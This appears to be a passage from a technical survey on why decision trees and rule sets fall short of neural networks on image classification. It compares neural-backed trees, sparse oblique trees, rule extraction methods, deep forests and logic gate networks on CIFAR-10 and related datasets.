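Their other experiments support the argument about position. Moving the window two pixels at a time instead of one lowered accuracy by at least 3 points, and moving it four pixels at a time lowered it by at least 5. Larger patches of 12 by 12 pixels did no better than small ones. Coates and Ng, in *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, stacked several layers of similar features and reached 82.0% accuracy, still well below a network trained on the labels.

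The experiments used a linear classifier rather than a tree. It computes one weighted sum per class over all 6,400 inputs, whereas a short rule can test only a few of them. The results show that pixels are poor inputs for a simple classifier, but they don't establish how well a few short rules would work with patch counts.

Boutay and colleagues also gave their rules information about small patches but still needed a very large rule set for CIFAR-10. However, each of their patch probabilities belongs to one fixed square, so a rule that tests for a wheel in one square does not apply when the wheel is in the next square. Their result is weaker evidence against better inputs than it appears, because patch probabilities solve only part of the problem with pixels.

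### Neural-Backed Decision Trees

In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) gave a tree the most processed inputs available, the features that a trained network computes just before its final layer. Their Neural-Backed Decision Tree (NBDT) replaces only that layer.

In an ordinary network, the final layer has a list of weights for every class, with one weight per feature. It computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, called the class score, and the highest score determines the label. An NBDT reaches the label through a series of smaller choices:

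1. Take the weight lists of all classes from the trained network and scale them to the same length.
2. Join the two most similar classes into a group, and continue joining the most similar classes or groups until they form a single tree. Wan and colleagues call this the induced hierarchy.
3. Give each group the average of the weight lists of its classes.
4. At each node, compute a weighted sum of the image's features for every branch, and convert the sums into probabilities that add up to 1.

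When a node has two branches, the choice depends on the difference between two weighted sums. That difference is itself a weighted sum, so the node is an oblique split on learned features.

The tree can choose a label in two ways. Hard inference follows the more probable branch at every node, like an ordinary decision tree, so it can't correct a mistake made at an earlier node. Soft inference multiplies the probabilities along the path to every leaf and picks the leaf with the highest product. Suppose the root gives "vehicle" 0.55 and "animal" 0.45, the vehicle node gives "car" 0.6 and "truck" 0.4, and the animal node gives "cat" 0.95 and "dog" 0.05. Hard inference follows "vehicle" and then chooses "car". Soft inference gives "car" 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 and "cat" 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.43, so it chooses "cat". The high probability of "cat" at the animal node more than makes up for the lower probability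 of "animal" at the root.

Ordinary training teaches a network to separate individual classes, not groups of classes such as animals and vehicles. Wan and colleagues therefore retrain the network with an added "tree supervision loss", which penalises a low path probability for the true class. They increase the weight of this loss gradually during training, because the hierarchy is of little use while the class weights are still changing a lot.

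"NBDT: Neural-Backed Decision Trees" compares the NBDT with two conventional trees on the features of ResNet18, a common image network. One chooses its splits by information gain, which, like the Gini index, favours splits that leave the classes less mixed. The other is grown with OC1, an older method for oblique trees. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and TinyImageNet has 200. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

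| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 network | 94.97 | 75.92 | 64.13 |
| Information-gain tree on its features | 93.97 | 64.45 | 52.09 |
| OC1 oblique tree on its features | 94.33 | 38.67 | 15.63 |
| NBDT without the extra loss, hard | 94.32 | 57.63 | 39.57 |
| NBDT without the extra loss, soft | 94.38 | 61.93 | 45.51 |
| NBDT with the extra loss, hard | 94.50 | 74.29 | 61.60 |
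| NBDT with the extra loss, soft | 94.82 | 77.09 | 63.77 |

The CIFAR-10 column is the best evidence that the inputs cause the loss of accuracy. An ordinary tree comes within one point of the network's accuracy and is over 60 points more accurate than the plain pixel tree. The inequality between accuracy and fidelity implies that this tree and the network agree on 89% to 99% of test images. With a larger network, WideResNet, the NBDT reached 97.55% accuracy, compared with the network's 97.62%.

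On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the information-gain tree is 11 and 12 points less accurate than the same network, and OC1 does much worse. Wan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the tree's structure fits chance patterns in the training data. Whatever the cause, good features are not enough for an ordinary tree to match the network when there are many classes.

The induced hierarchy alone does not explain the NBDT's better results. Without the extra loss, the NBDT is less accurate than the information-gain tree on both larger sets of classes. Retraining raises the accuracy of soft inference on CIFAR-100 by 15 points, but it changes the features to suit the tree, so the result is a new network with a tree at the end rather than a surrogate of the original.

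#### What the nodes respond to

The nodes of an NBDT have no names, so Wan and colleagues propose names using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. A node above "cat" and "dog" becomes "mammal", the most specific term that covers both. They then test each name on photographs of classes absent from the network's training data. A CIFAR-10 node named "animal or vehicle" sent 80% to 95% of these photographs down the expected branch.

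Some nodes respond to the setting instead of the object. The tree sent 88% of seashore photographs to a group of vehicles with blue surroundings, although the photographs contained no vehicles. The node names also depend on the network's accuracy. In the tree from a less accurate network, "frog", "cat" and "airplane" formed one group, though they share no obvious visual feature.

In one survey, participants saw explanations for three predictions and had to identify the incorrect prediction. They succeeded in 237 of 600 responses when the explanations were the NBDT's sequences of decisions, and in 87 of 600 when they were saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an image. Random guessing would give about 200, so the NBDT explanations helped only a little, and the saliency maps misled people. Wan and colleagues point out that the survey left out the tree's final decision, where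 about 37% of its errors occur.

In another survey, which used heavily blurred photographs, people trusted the NBDT more than its accuracy justified. They agreed with it in 52% of responses, although it was right in only 30% of cases.

### Trees on earlier layers

One objection to the high CIFAR-10 scores is that the images are already nearly sorted by class when the tree receives the network's features. The network's final layer can only compute one weighted sum per class, so training pushes the earlier layers to produce features that weighted sums can separate.

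The NBDT is an extreme case because Wan and colleagues can run the entire tree from the network's class scores, averaging the scores of the classes in each group. For CIFAR-10, a root that separates animals from vehicles compares the average of six class scores with the average of four. The ten scores already determine the network's label, and the tree only compares them in steps. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether rules could replace the earlier layers. Whether rules over such features explain anything is a separate question.

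Trees trained on features from earlier layers are a harder test because the tree has to do more of the classification itself. In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021) trained trees on the 8,192 features from the last convolutional layer of VGG16, before the fully connected layers that normally turn them into a label. They used 64 by 64 pixel photographs from 16 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection, with 1,000 training images per class.

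Their trees are oblique but sparse, with most weights at each node equal to zero. The training method, Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), starts from a complete tree with random weights and improves it repeatedly instead of growing it from the top. At each node, it checks which branch would currently give the better result for each image, then fits a linear classifier to send each image down that branch. A penalty on weight size pushes many weights to zero and removes nodes that no longer separate anything.

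In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán applied a modified version to Fashion-MNIST, using features from the last convolutional layer of LeNet-5, a small early network. They adjusted each node's penalty to the number of images that reach it, because the original method left the root with far more weights than the lower nodes. Both studies also trained CART on the same features.

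| | 16 ImageNet classes, VGG16 | Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 8,192 | 400 |
| Network accuracy | 93.2% | about 89% |
| Sparse oblique tree | 92.1%, 39 nodes | 88.3%, 23 nodes |
| CART | 78.8%, 1,381 nodes | 76.6%, 5,567 nodes |

The sparse oblique trees lose only about one point in both cases, with few more leaves than there are classes. CART loses 12 to 14 points and needs a far larger tree. The search method explains little of this gap. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also trained an axis-aligned tree with TAO, and it reached 78.2% with 4,400 nodes. Features from this layer therefore work well only when a split can combine many of them instead of testing one.

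On Fashion-MNIST, these features may not help an axis-aligned tree at all. The CART tree that Bertsimas and colleagues trained directly on pixels scored 79.97%, over 3 points more than CART scored on the LeNet-5 features. The two experiments may have used different settings, so a direct comparison could reverse the order, but a large benefit from the features seems unlikely. Fashion-MNIST pictures are centred and show one item each, which makes their pixels better inputs than those of CIFAR-10.

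On MNIST, oblique trees are more accurate when trained on a neural network's features than on pixels. Hada and colleagues cite 94.3% accuracy for a sparse oblique tree with 75 nodes trained on pixels, while the same kind of tree trained on LeNet5 features reached 98.5% with 27 nodes.

A further experiment suggests that the individual features matter, not only the information they contain together. Hada and colleagues rotated the VGG16 features, which mixes them without losing information. Trees that could use every feature did as well as before, since a weighted sum can undo the mixing, but accuracy fell to 88.7% when the penalty forced the trees to use few features. The network's own features therefore seem to work in small groups that belong to particular classes, so they suit short rules better than an arbitrary mixture does. The groups are small relative to the whole layer but still large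 for a reader to follow. The 39-node tree uses 1,366 features, and setting all the others to zero left the network's accuracy about the same.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán traced which parts of the image individual nodes depend on. The root of their best tree combines 122 features, and the node that separates coats from shirts uses 193. The node that separates sneakers from bags uses only 32, mostly from the upper left of the image, where a bag has a corner and a shoe leaves a gap. When they drew the missing corner onto a bag that the network had misclassified as a shoe, both the tree and the network labelled it correctly. This node depends on position because the layer applies 16 filters at 25 positions each, and the tree treats each position as a separate input. Such splits work for centred clothes, but a tree for CIFAR-10 would again need different splits for different positions.

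Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, followed the sorting through an entire network. They trained fully connected networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units each on MNIST and recorded which units in each layer were on (above zero) or off for every image. For each layer, they then trained a CART decision tree to predict the digit from these on-off patterns. The results below are averages over three networks.

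| Hidden layer | Different on-off patterns among 55,000 training images | Splits in the tree | Test accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 97.85% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

In the first layer, nearly every image has its own pattern. By the tenth layer, the 55,000 images share fewer than 200 patterns, and the tree needs only nine splits, the minimum for ten classes. The objection is therefore correct about the last layers, where the images are almost completely sorted.

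The tree built on the third layer has an accuracy within half a point of the best tree's, but it has 184 splits. Between the third and tenth layers, accuracy rises by only 0.3 points while the tree shrinks to a twentieth of its size. On this task, the layers after the third mainly make the rules shorter. Mouton and Davel left more complex images for later work, so it is unclear how early in a CIFAR-10 network a tree of readable size would become accurate.

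## The view that readable rules are too few and too shallow

The later layers of Mouton and Davel's digit networks mainly made the rules shorter, because those layers had already computed results that a tree built on earlier features must include in its rules. A network can compute an intermediate result once and use it in many later calculations, but a flat rule set must repeat the conditions for that result in every rule that needs it. This suggests a second explanation for the gap on CIFAR-10. Even with good inputs, a rule set short enough to read may have too few rules to cover all the combinations of inputs that make up a class.

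### Two functions of ten inputs

Suppose an object has ten yes-or-no inputs and belongs to a class if an odd number of them are "yes". This function is called parity. Changing any one input always changes the class, so a rule that leaves out an input must be wrong for some objects. Every correct rule therefore tests all ten inputs and covers only one of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations. Half of the combinations have an odd number of "yes" inputs, so describing the class takes 512 rules with ten conditions each. A decision tree also has to label the other half, so it needs 1,024 leaves.

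The same function takes only nine XOR gates. An XOR gate has two inputs and outputs "yes" if exactly one of them is "yes". The first gate combines inputs 1 and 2, the next combines that result with input 3, and so on. Each output is "yes" if the number of "yes" inputs so far is odd, so later gates don't need the earlier inputs. With 20 inputs, parity takes 524,288 rules or 19 gates.

Suppose the class requires at least five of the ten inputs to be "yes". Each choice of five inputs gives one rule, which makes 252 rules. No shorter list can describe the class. If a single rule covered two different combinations with exactly five "yes" inputs, it could require "yes" only for the inputs they share, and they share at most four. It would then also cover a combination with only four "yes" inputs, which is outside the class.

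An M-of-N rule expresses this class in one line. A single artificial neuron can also represent it by adding the ten inputs and checking whether the sum exceeds 4.5.

| Class | And-rules | Leaves in a decision tree | Shorter form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number of "yes" inputs | 512 | 1,024 | 9 XOR gates |
| At least 5 of 10 | 252 | 462 | 1 M-of-N rule or 1 neuron |

### Whether photographs resemble these functions

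These examples are artificial. Relations like XOR do occur between neighbouring pixels, as in the edge example, but parity is a poor model of the class of a whole image, because changing one pixel in a picture of a cat does not turn it into a picture of something else.

An "at least 5 of 10" rule is more plausible. A truck is still recognisable when a tree hides its front wheels or the picture cuts off its cab, so the class seems to depend on having enough evidence rather than one fixed combination of parts.

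A surrogate also doesn't have to be perfect, which weakens the argument when classes depend on counting. An exact description can need far more rules than a good approximation. If all 1,024 combinations are equally common, always answering "yes" to "at least 5 of 10" is right 62% of the time. The best tree of depth five is right 75% of the time, and the best tree of depth eight 88%. For parity, though, every tree with a depth below ten is right only half the time.

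Results for trees on CIFAR-10 do not settle which case is closer. Bertsimas and colleagues gained less than a point by quadrupling the number of leaves. This could mean that the classes need far more leaves, that the inputs were unsuitable, or that there were too few training images.

### Converting a network into a tree

Decision trees can compute the same functions as many neural networks. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) describes EC-DT, a method that converts a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) into a tree with exactly the same predictions. ReLUs are the most common type of hidden unit. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

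A small network for XOR shows how the conversion works. Its inputs *A* and *B* are 0 or 1, its hidden units compute max(0, *A* − *B*) and max(0, *B* − *A*), and its output is the sum of the two. The tree has one test for each hidden unit:

1. Test whether *A* − *B* > 0, which decides whether the first unit is on.
2. On each branch, test whether *B* − *A* > 0, which decides whether the second unit is on.
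3. At each leaf, write down what the network computes when exactly those units are on.

If only the first unit is on, the output is *A* − *B*. If only the second is on, it is *B* − *A*, and if both are off, it is 0. They can't both be on at once, so no input reaches the fourth leaf.

Deeper layers work the same way. Once the tree has determined which units in a layer are on, each of those units equals a known weighted sum of the original inputs, and the rest equal zero. Each unit in the next layer is then also a weighted sum of the original inputs before its own on-off test. At a leaf, the tree applies the same formula the network would apply to that input, so their predictions always match.

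The tree can become very large because each hidden unit doubles the number of possible on-off patterns. A network with *n* hidden units can produce a tree with up to 2^*n* leaves. Nguyen and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of five units each on 16 small tabular datasets, which allows up to 1,024 leaves. After pruning, the trees had between 10 and 81 leaves on average and still matched the networks' accuracy, because most patterns are impossible or rare.

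Image networks have far more units. A convolutional layer that applies 64 filters at 32 × 32 positions has 65,536 of them, so a path through the tree would contain 65,536 tests for that layer alone. In the first layer of Mouton and Davel's networks, almost every training image had its own pattern, so an exact tree would have nearly one leaf per image even if it left out patterns that never occurred in training. Exact conversion shows that a faithful tree exists but doesn't show how small it could be. Many patterns lead to the same label, so a much smaller tree might still make almost the same predictions.

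The conditions are also hard to read. On a table of colours from photographs of people, C5, a conventional tree learner, produced the rule "blue above 92, green at most 157 and red above 231 means skin". An EC-DT rule for the same class has 11 conditions such as "−0.47 × blue + 1.51 × green + 0.04 × red > −5.23". For a CIFAR-10 image, each condition could have 3,072 weights instead of three.

These weighted sums can affect accuracy more than the number of leaves does. On the tabular dataset *balance*, the C5 trees extracted from the networks averaged 19 leaves and 78% accuracy, while the EC-DT trees averaged 20 leaves and 95%.

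### ECLAIRE

Older methods that extract rules from deep networks produce rule sets that grow similarly fast. DeepRED and its faster successor, REM-D, start with rules on the last hidden layer and substitute backward one layer at a time until they reach the inputs.

Suppose a rule has three conditions, and each can be met in four ways, where each way consists of two conditions on the previous layer. Combining these gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules with six conditions each. If each of those conditions can again be met in four ways, every rule becomes 4^6 = 4,096 rules, for a total of 262,144. Townsend and colleagues warn of the same combinatorial explosion when ERIC is applied to more layers and filters.

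Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid it with a method called ECLAIRE:

1. For each hidden layer, learn rules that predict the network's label from the activity of that layer.
2. Take the whole "if" part of each rule and record whether it is true or false for every training example.
3. Learn new rules that predict this true-or-false answer directly from the original inputs.
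4. Keep the new rules that predict "true", and give them the label of the rule they replace.
5. Combine the rules from all layers and let them vote.

In the example above, the three conditions become a single yes-or-no question. If four rules on the inputs are enough to answer it, they replace the 64. No layer's rules depend on another's, so errors do not build up from layer to layer. The running time grows linearly with the number of layers, while that of the older methods can grow exponentially.

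Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested ECLAIRE on six tasks, none of which used photographs. One was an artificial XOR task in which only two of the ten inputs mattered. Two predicted types of breast cancer from gene activity, and two classified particle measurements (MAGIC and MiniBooNE). The last, Letter Recognition, has 26 classes but describes each letter with 16 summary numbers instead of pixels. El-Din and colleagues also used MAGIC in comparisons of their 2026 method, with the same network design as the teacher.

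The table compares ECLAIRE with REM-D and a pedagogical method that trains C5.0 trees on the network's labels. Each cell gives fidelity in percent, followed by the average number of rules.

| Task | C5.0 on the network's labels | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0 (no usable rule) | 88.2 (3,337) | 91.4 (87) |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 93.0 (22) | 92.3 (1,573) | 94.7 (48) |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3 (13) | 89.4 (71) | 89.4 (30) |
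| MAGIC | 85.4 (58) | 81.1 (3,617) | 87.4 (396) |
| MiniBooNE | 94.1 (151) | 87.3 (1,183) | 94.6 (1,485) |
| Letter Recognition | 60.3 (468) | 4.0 (13,144) | 55.7 (1,219) |

ECLAIRE usually needs far fewer rules than REM-D. On the XOR task, the pedagogical method finds nothing, for the same reason that a greedy program misses the two pixels in the edge example. The network's hidden layers already contain useful combinations of the inputs, which ECLAIRE can turn into rules one at a time.

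On the five real tabular datasets, however, using the hidden layers gains at most two points over the pedagogical method, and it loses almost five on Letter Recognition. These datasets seem to contain few patterns that resemble XOR.

The results on the letters task also suggest that extracted rules may do poorly on harder tasks. The network was 95% accurate, but ECLAIRE's best variant, which also learns rules directly from the inputs, matched the network's predictions on only 64.7% of examples. It used 1,842 rules for just 16 inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that, with more classes, fewer examples satisfy each intermediate rule, which makes the second step of learning harder.

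### Rules for one layer at a time

Another option is to describe each layer with its own rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured how accurate such rules can be at different levels of complexity. They chose M-of-N rules because these resemble neurons whose inputs all have equal weight.

For each hidden unit, their method first turns the unit and its inputs into yes-or-no conditions by choosing a threshold for each. It sorts the inputs by the size of their weights, then tries every M-of-N rule that uses the first *N* of them. For a unit with 128 inputs, this means 8,256 ordinary rules instead of an astronomical number of possible combinations. The method keeps the rule with the lowest value of

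error + *β* × complexity,

where error is the share of test images on which the rule and the unit disagree, and *β* sets the penalty for complexity. Complexity is based on the number of conditions in the equivalent list of and-rules, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. For a unit with ten inputs, "at least 5 of 10" scores the maximum of 1, because its 252 and-rules contain 1,260 conditions. The measure therefore gives no credit for how short the M-of-N form looks.

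For one unit in a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, simpler rules were less accurate. The most accurate rule was a 5-of-13 rule, which would take 1,287 and-rules to write out. A 3-of-4 rule made 1.7 times as many errors, and a single condition made about five times as many. Counting how many conditions hold therefore describes at least one unit in a real image network fairly well.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez then plotted error against complexity for three MNIST networks. Each network had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and a final layer that scores the classes. Two were trained on labels, one with ReLU activations and the other with tanh, which levels off for large positive and negative inputs. The first three layers of the third were trained as an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input.

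The lowest achievable error in each layer was about the same for the ReLU and tanh networks, but rules for the tanh network could be much simpler before they lost accuracy. In one comparison, the tanh rules had 6.6% error at a complexity of 0.18 and 8.4% at 0.048, while the autoencoder rules had 6.1% at 0.144 and 9.6% at 0.053. In both networks trained on labels, the third layer was the hardest to describe with rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think this is because many inputs each matter too little to be included in a rule but have a large effect together.

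These errors are for single layers, because every rule received its inputs from the real network. Chaining the rules would compound the errors. If a rule depends on ten units, and each of those units' rules is independently wrong 6% of the time, all ten inputs are correct only 54% of the time.

The final layer was much easier to describe, except in the network built on an autoencoder. A small penalty on complexity produced short rules that were 98.7% accurate on MNIST and 98.8% on Fashion-MNIST. These scores are less impressive than they look because each rule concerns a single class, and with ten equally common classes, a rule that always outputs "no" is 90% accurate.

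Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain the inside of a network. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because their search considers only M-of-N rules in one fixed order of inputs. On two small networks, CORELS, a more thorough search program, found rules one to three points more accurate at about the same complexity. Odense and d'Avila Garcez did not test CIFAR-10.

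### Rules that slide across the image

*Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* (Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues, 2021) includes CIFAR-10. Each rule describes a small window of pixels that slides across the image like a filter. For a 3 by 3 window, a rule might be "pixel 6 is on and pixel 8 is off, or pixel 9 is on". The rule's length depends on the size of the window, not the image, so a pattern that can appear in 784 positions needs only one rule.

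The method requires a network whose hidden layers output only two values. Burkhardt and colleagues first reduce every colour channel to black and white by dithering, which imitates shades with patterns of dots. They then train a network with two convolutional layers, a pooling layer and a final layer. For each filter, they look for a rule with up to 40 alternatives joined by "or", each made up of conditions joined by "and".

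The search starts with a random rule and repeatedly picks an example that the rule gets wrong. If the rule should have applied, the search removes conditions from one of the rule's alternatives, and if it should not have applied, the search adds a condition. A pooling layer needs no search, because taking the maximum of several on-off values is the same as joining them with "or".

The output of the first set of rules is the input for learning the next set. Later rules can therefore adapt to some of the earlier errors, and the rules don't need to be expanded into one flat list.

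The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not as ten-class tasks. Each run separated one class from the other nine, with equal numbers of images on both sides, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The scores are not comparable with ten-class accuracy. Burkhardt and colleagues plot them in charts, give exact values in a supplement and report these comparisons:

- The layered rules agreed with the network more often than rules learned from its inputs and outputs alone. This held on all three datasets, and the advantage was largest on CIFAR-10.
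- The network was more accurate than every set of rules on all three datasets.
- On CIFAR-10, the layered rules were slightly more accurate than flat rules trained on the true labels (p = 0.04). The difference from flat rules trained on the network's labels could be due to chance (p = 0.08).
- With decision trees in place of the random search, the layered version was significantly more accurate than both flat versions on CIFAR-10.

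The layered rules' larger advantage on CIFAR-10 is some evidence that classifying photographs depends more on intermediate results than classifying digits does. But the advantage may not come from depth alone, because only the layered rules can slide across the image. Burkhardt and colleagues also think dithering probably caused part of the poor performance on CIFAR-10.

The rules are still hard to read. Each filter has 40 alternatives, too many to examine one by one, so Burkhardt and colleagues add them together into a single picture. The pictures they show come from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and use a window as large as the whole image, so the window doesn't slide. They acknowledge that the formulas are too large for people to inspect on real data, and they see automatic checks of a network's behaviour as the formulas' main use.

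### Stacked forests

If shallowness is the problem, stacking simple models in layers should help even without a neural network. Zhou and Feng (2017) tried this with decision trees in *Deep Forest*. They point out that an ordinary tree also works in steps, but every step tests the original inputs, so the tree never creates new features for later steps to use.

Their system, gcForest, passes an image through several levels of forests. In the basic design, each level has four forests of 500 trees. Each forest outputs a probability for each class, which gives 4 × 10 = 40 new numbers for CIFAR-10. The next level receives these numbers along with its other inputs. Training adds levels until accuracy on held-out data stops improving.

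Before the first level, gcForest slides windows of several sizes across the image. For each window size, two forests learn to predict the image's class from the window's contents, and their outputs replace the raw pixels. These outputs resemble the patch probabilities of Boutay and colleagues, except that they come from forests.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary random forest reached 50.17% accuracy, and gcForest reached 61.78% with its default settings, 63.37% with five window sizes, and 69.00% with boosted trees, as in XGBoost. These gains of 12 to 19 points over the random forest show that trees can benefit from intermediate results. But gcForest adds sliding windows as well as levels, so some of the gain comes from better inputs. Zhou and Feng call the importance of layer-by-layer processing a conjecture without rigorous justification.

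The model has too many trees for anyone to read. With three window sizes, the sliding stage has 3,000, and every level adds another 2,000. The best version is less than half a percentage point more accurate than Bertsimas and colleagues' single soft tree with convolutional splits, which scored 68.64%.

### Networks of logic gates

Logic gate networks are built from even simpler parts than trees. Each gate takes two yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output. There are 16 possible gates, since each of the four input combinations can lead to either output. The network's inputs are yes-or-no comparisons of pixel values with thresholds, such as "this red value is above 0.5". Each class has its own group of output gates, and the network predicts the class with the most "yes" outputs.

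Gradient descent can't adjust a gate directly, because switching from AND to XOR is a discrete change. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, a 2022 paper, solves this by training with probabilities. For inputs *a* and *b* between 0 and 1, AND becomes *a* × *b* and XOR becomes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, these give 0.18 and 0.74. Each position in the network starts as a weighted mixture of all 16 gates, and training shifts the weights. The finished network keeps only the highest-weighted gate in each position.

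In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, the connections between gates are random and fixed. *LILogic Net* (2025) also learns the connections. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) instead arranges the gates into small trees that slide across the image. Each tree has seven gates in three levels and takes eight inputs from a small window. The network has four stages of these trees, and each stage ends by joining neighbouring outputs with "or". With the final layers included, a signal passes through 23 layers of gates.

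Making the network this deep required another change. With random starting weights, the mixtures drift towards 0.5 after a few layers, and the training signal shrinks by a factor of 5 to 10 at every gate. Earlier networks therefore worked well only up to six layers. Petersen and colleagues start each gate with a weight of about 90% on passing its first input along unchanged. Information then reaches the later layers from the start of training, and training replaces the pass-through gates where another operation works better.

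| Type of network | Gates | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, fixed connections | 8,000 | 44.08% |
| One layer, learned connections | 8,000 | 52.27% |
| Random connections | 48,000 | 51.27% |
| Random connections | 512,000 | 57.39% |
| Random connections | 5.12 million | 62.14% |
| Sliding trees | 61 million | 86.29% |

The last row is strong evidence against the idea that logic is inherently unsuited to images. Apart from the thresholds at the start and the count at the end, this network uses only yes-or-no operations. It learned from the true labels and is not a surrogate, but at its accuracy it would agree with a 95% accurate teacher on 81% to 91% of test images.

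The number of gates explains little of the improvement by itself. Among the networks with random connections, going from 48,000 to 5.12 million gates adds only 11 points. The sliding trees then add 24 points with 12 times as many gates, but they are also deeper and can find a pattern anywhere in the image. These scores alone do not show how much each of those two changes contributes.

Results from the smallest networks suggest that depth is not always useful. In *LILogic Net*, single-layer networks were the most accurate wherever memory allowed the full method. Such a network only takes a vote among 8,000 conditions on two inputs each, yet it is slightly more accurate than the network of 48,000 gates with random connections.

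It also does about as well as the flat rule set of Boutay and colleagues, which labels 51% of test images correctly without using its teacher network. Those 22,233 rules would take about 66,000 AND gates to write out, and they have an advantage because their inputs are patch probabilities. At this level of accuracy, flat rules seem to lose little compared with the layered design, which is clearly more accurate only in models far too large to read.

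### Whether logic gates are readable

Anyone can understand a single gate and, with enough time, could follow an image through the whole network by hand. At one gate per second, checking all 61 million would take almost two years.

That figure counts a separate copy of each sliding tree for every position, so a reader has fewer gates to learn. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) describes networks with the same four-stage plan, whose stages have *W*, 4*W*, 16*W* and 32*W* different trees. If the largest network of Petersen and colleagues, where *W* is 2,048, follows these proportions, it has 53 × 2,048 = 108,544 different trees. Their copies and the "or" gates would add up to about 57 million gates, which fits the published total. At one minute per tree, a reader would need about 226 eight-hour days to study them all.

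Even that reader might not understand the network. First-stage trees refer to pixels, but second-stage trees refer to the unnamed outputs of first-stage trees. To explain a fourth-stage tree, the reader has to work out what its eight inputs respond to, then what their inputs respond to, and so on back to the pixels. Writing every rule in terms of pixels would remove the unnamed outputs but bring back the rapid growth that makes flat rule sets so long. The final vote is also hard to explain, because a label depends on how many outputs in a large group are "yes" rather than on a single path.

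## The view that each rule sees too few images

Suitable inputs and a large enough rule set make an accurate classifier possible, but a learning program has to find it from 50,000 training images. Every split in a decision tree divides the images between two branches, and the program can use only the images in a branch to choose that branch's tests and labels. At the lower levels, there may be too few images left to choose well. Any method that fits rules to examples faces this problem. Exact conversion of a network into a tree avoids it because the tests come from the network's weights.

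### Images per leaf

A balanced tree of depth ten has 1,024 leaves, so each leaf gets about 49 of the 50,000 images. One level above the leaves, the training algorithm has about 98 images with which to choose each split from 783,000 possible single-pixel tests.

With so many tests and so few images, some tests will separate the classes well by chance. Suppose a node holds two classes in equal numbers, and none of the 3,072 inputs is related to the class. Splitting any input at its median then sorts about half of the images correctly. At the root, with 50,000 images, the best of 3,072 independent inputs would sort about 51% correctly. At a node with 98 images, the best would sort about 69% correctly, but still only half of new images. The tree would usually choose it over an input that is related to the classes and sorts 60% of all images correctly. Correlation between neighbouring pixels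 leaves fewer independent chances for a lucky result, but the choice of thresholds adds more.

Frosst and Hinton (2017) point out in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* that the lower parts of a tree tend to overfit unless the training set is exponentially large compared with the tree's depth. Keeping 49 images per leaf at depth 20 would take about 51 million images. In a neural network, by contrast, every training image can adjust every weight, and a convolutional filter learns from all positions in every image.

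The rules that Boutay and colleagues extracted from their networks cover an average of 473 training images each on MNIST but only 6.22 on CIFAR-10. Every rule matches the teacher on all the training images it covers, but matching on six images is weak evidence that a rule will match on new ones. A rule that agrees with the teacher 60% of the time would match on all six about once in 20 tries, while even a rule that agrees 99% of the time would match on all 473 less than once in 100 tries. Indeed, when a CIFAR-10 test image activates a rule, the rule matches the teacher's label only about 68% of the time.

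Low coverage may itself result from poor inputs. Every rule must match the teacher perfectly, so if no short combination of inputs separates a class cleanly, the rules cover few images. Doubling the training set would not necessarily double coverage, because some new images would contradict existing rules and the algorithm would have to add more conditions.

### Boosted and single trees

Rambhatla, Jones and Chellappa (2021), in *To Boost or not to Boost*, compared one large tree with a series of small trees that had the same total number of leaves. The trees split on simple filters that add up the pixel values in some rectangles and subtract the sum for neighbouring rectangles. There were 2,912 filters, each applied to three colour channels, so the program could choose from 8,736 filter values at every node.

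For CIFAR-10, Rambhatla and colleagues trained 20 trees of 64 leaves each by boosting. After each tree, boosting gives more weight to the images that tree got wrong, so they count more in training the next one. The final label comes from a weighted sum of all the trees' outputs. For comparison, they also grew a single tree with the same total of 1,280 leaves.

As the single tree grew, its accuracy rose on the training images but fell on the test images, a clear sign of overfitting. The boosted trees improved on both. They were much more accurate than the single tree on the test images, but not on the training images once the number of leaves was large. The results on CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern.

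One possible explanation is the number of images per leaf. The single tree divides 50,000 images among 1,280 leaves, or about 39 per leaf on average. Each boosted tree uses the full training set but has only 64 leaves, so each leaf has about 781 images on average.

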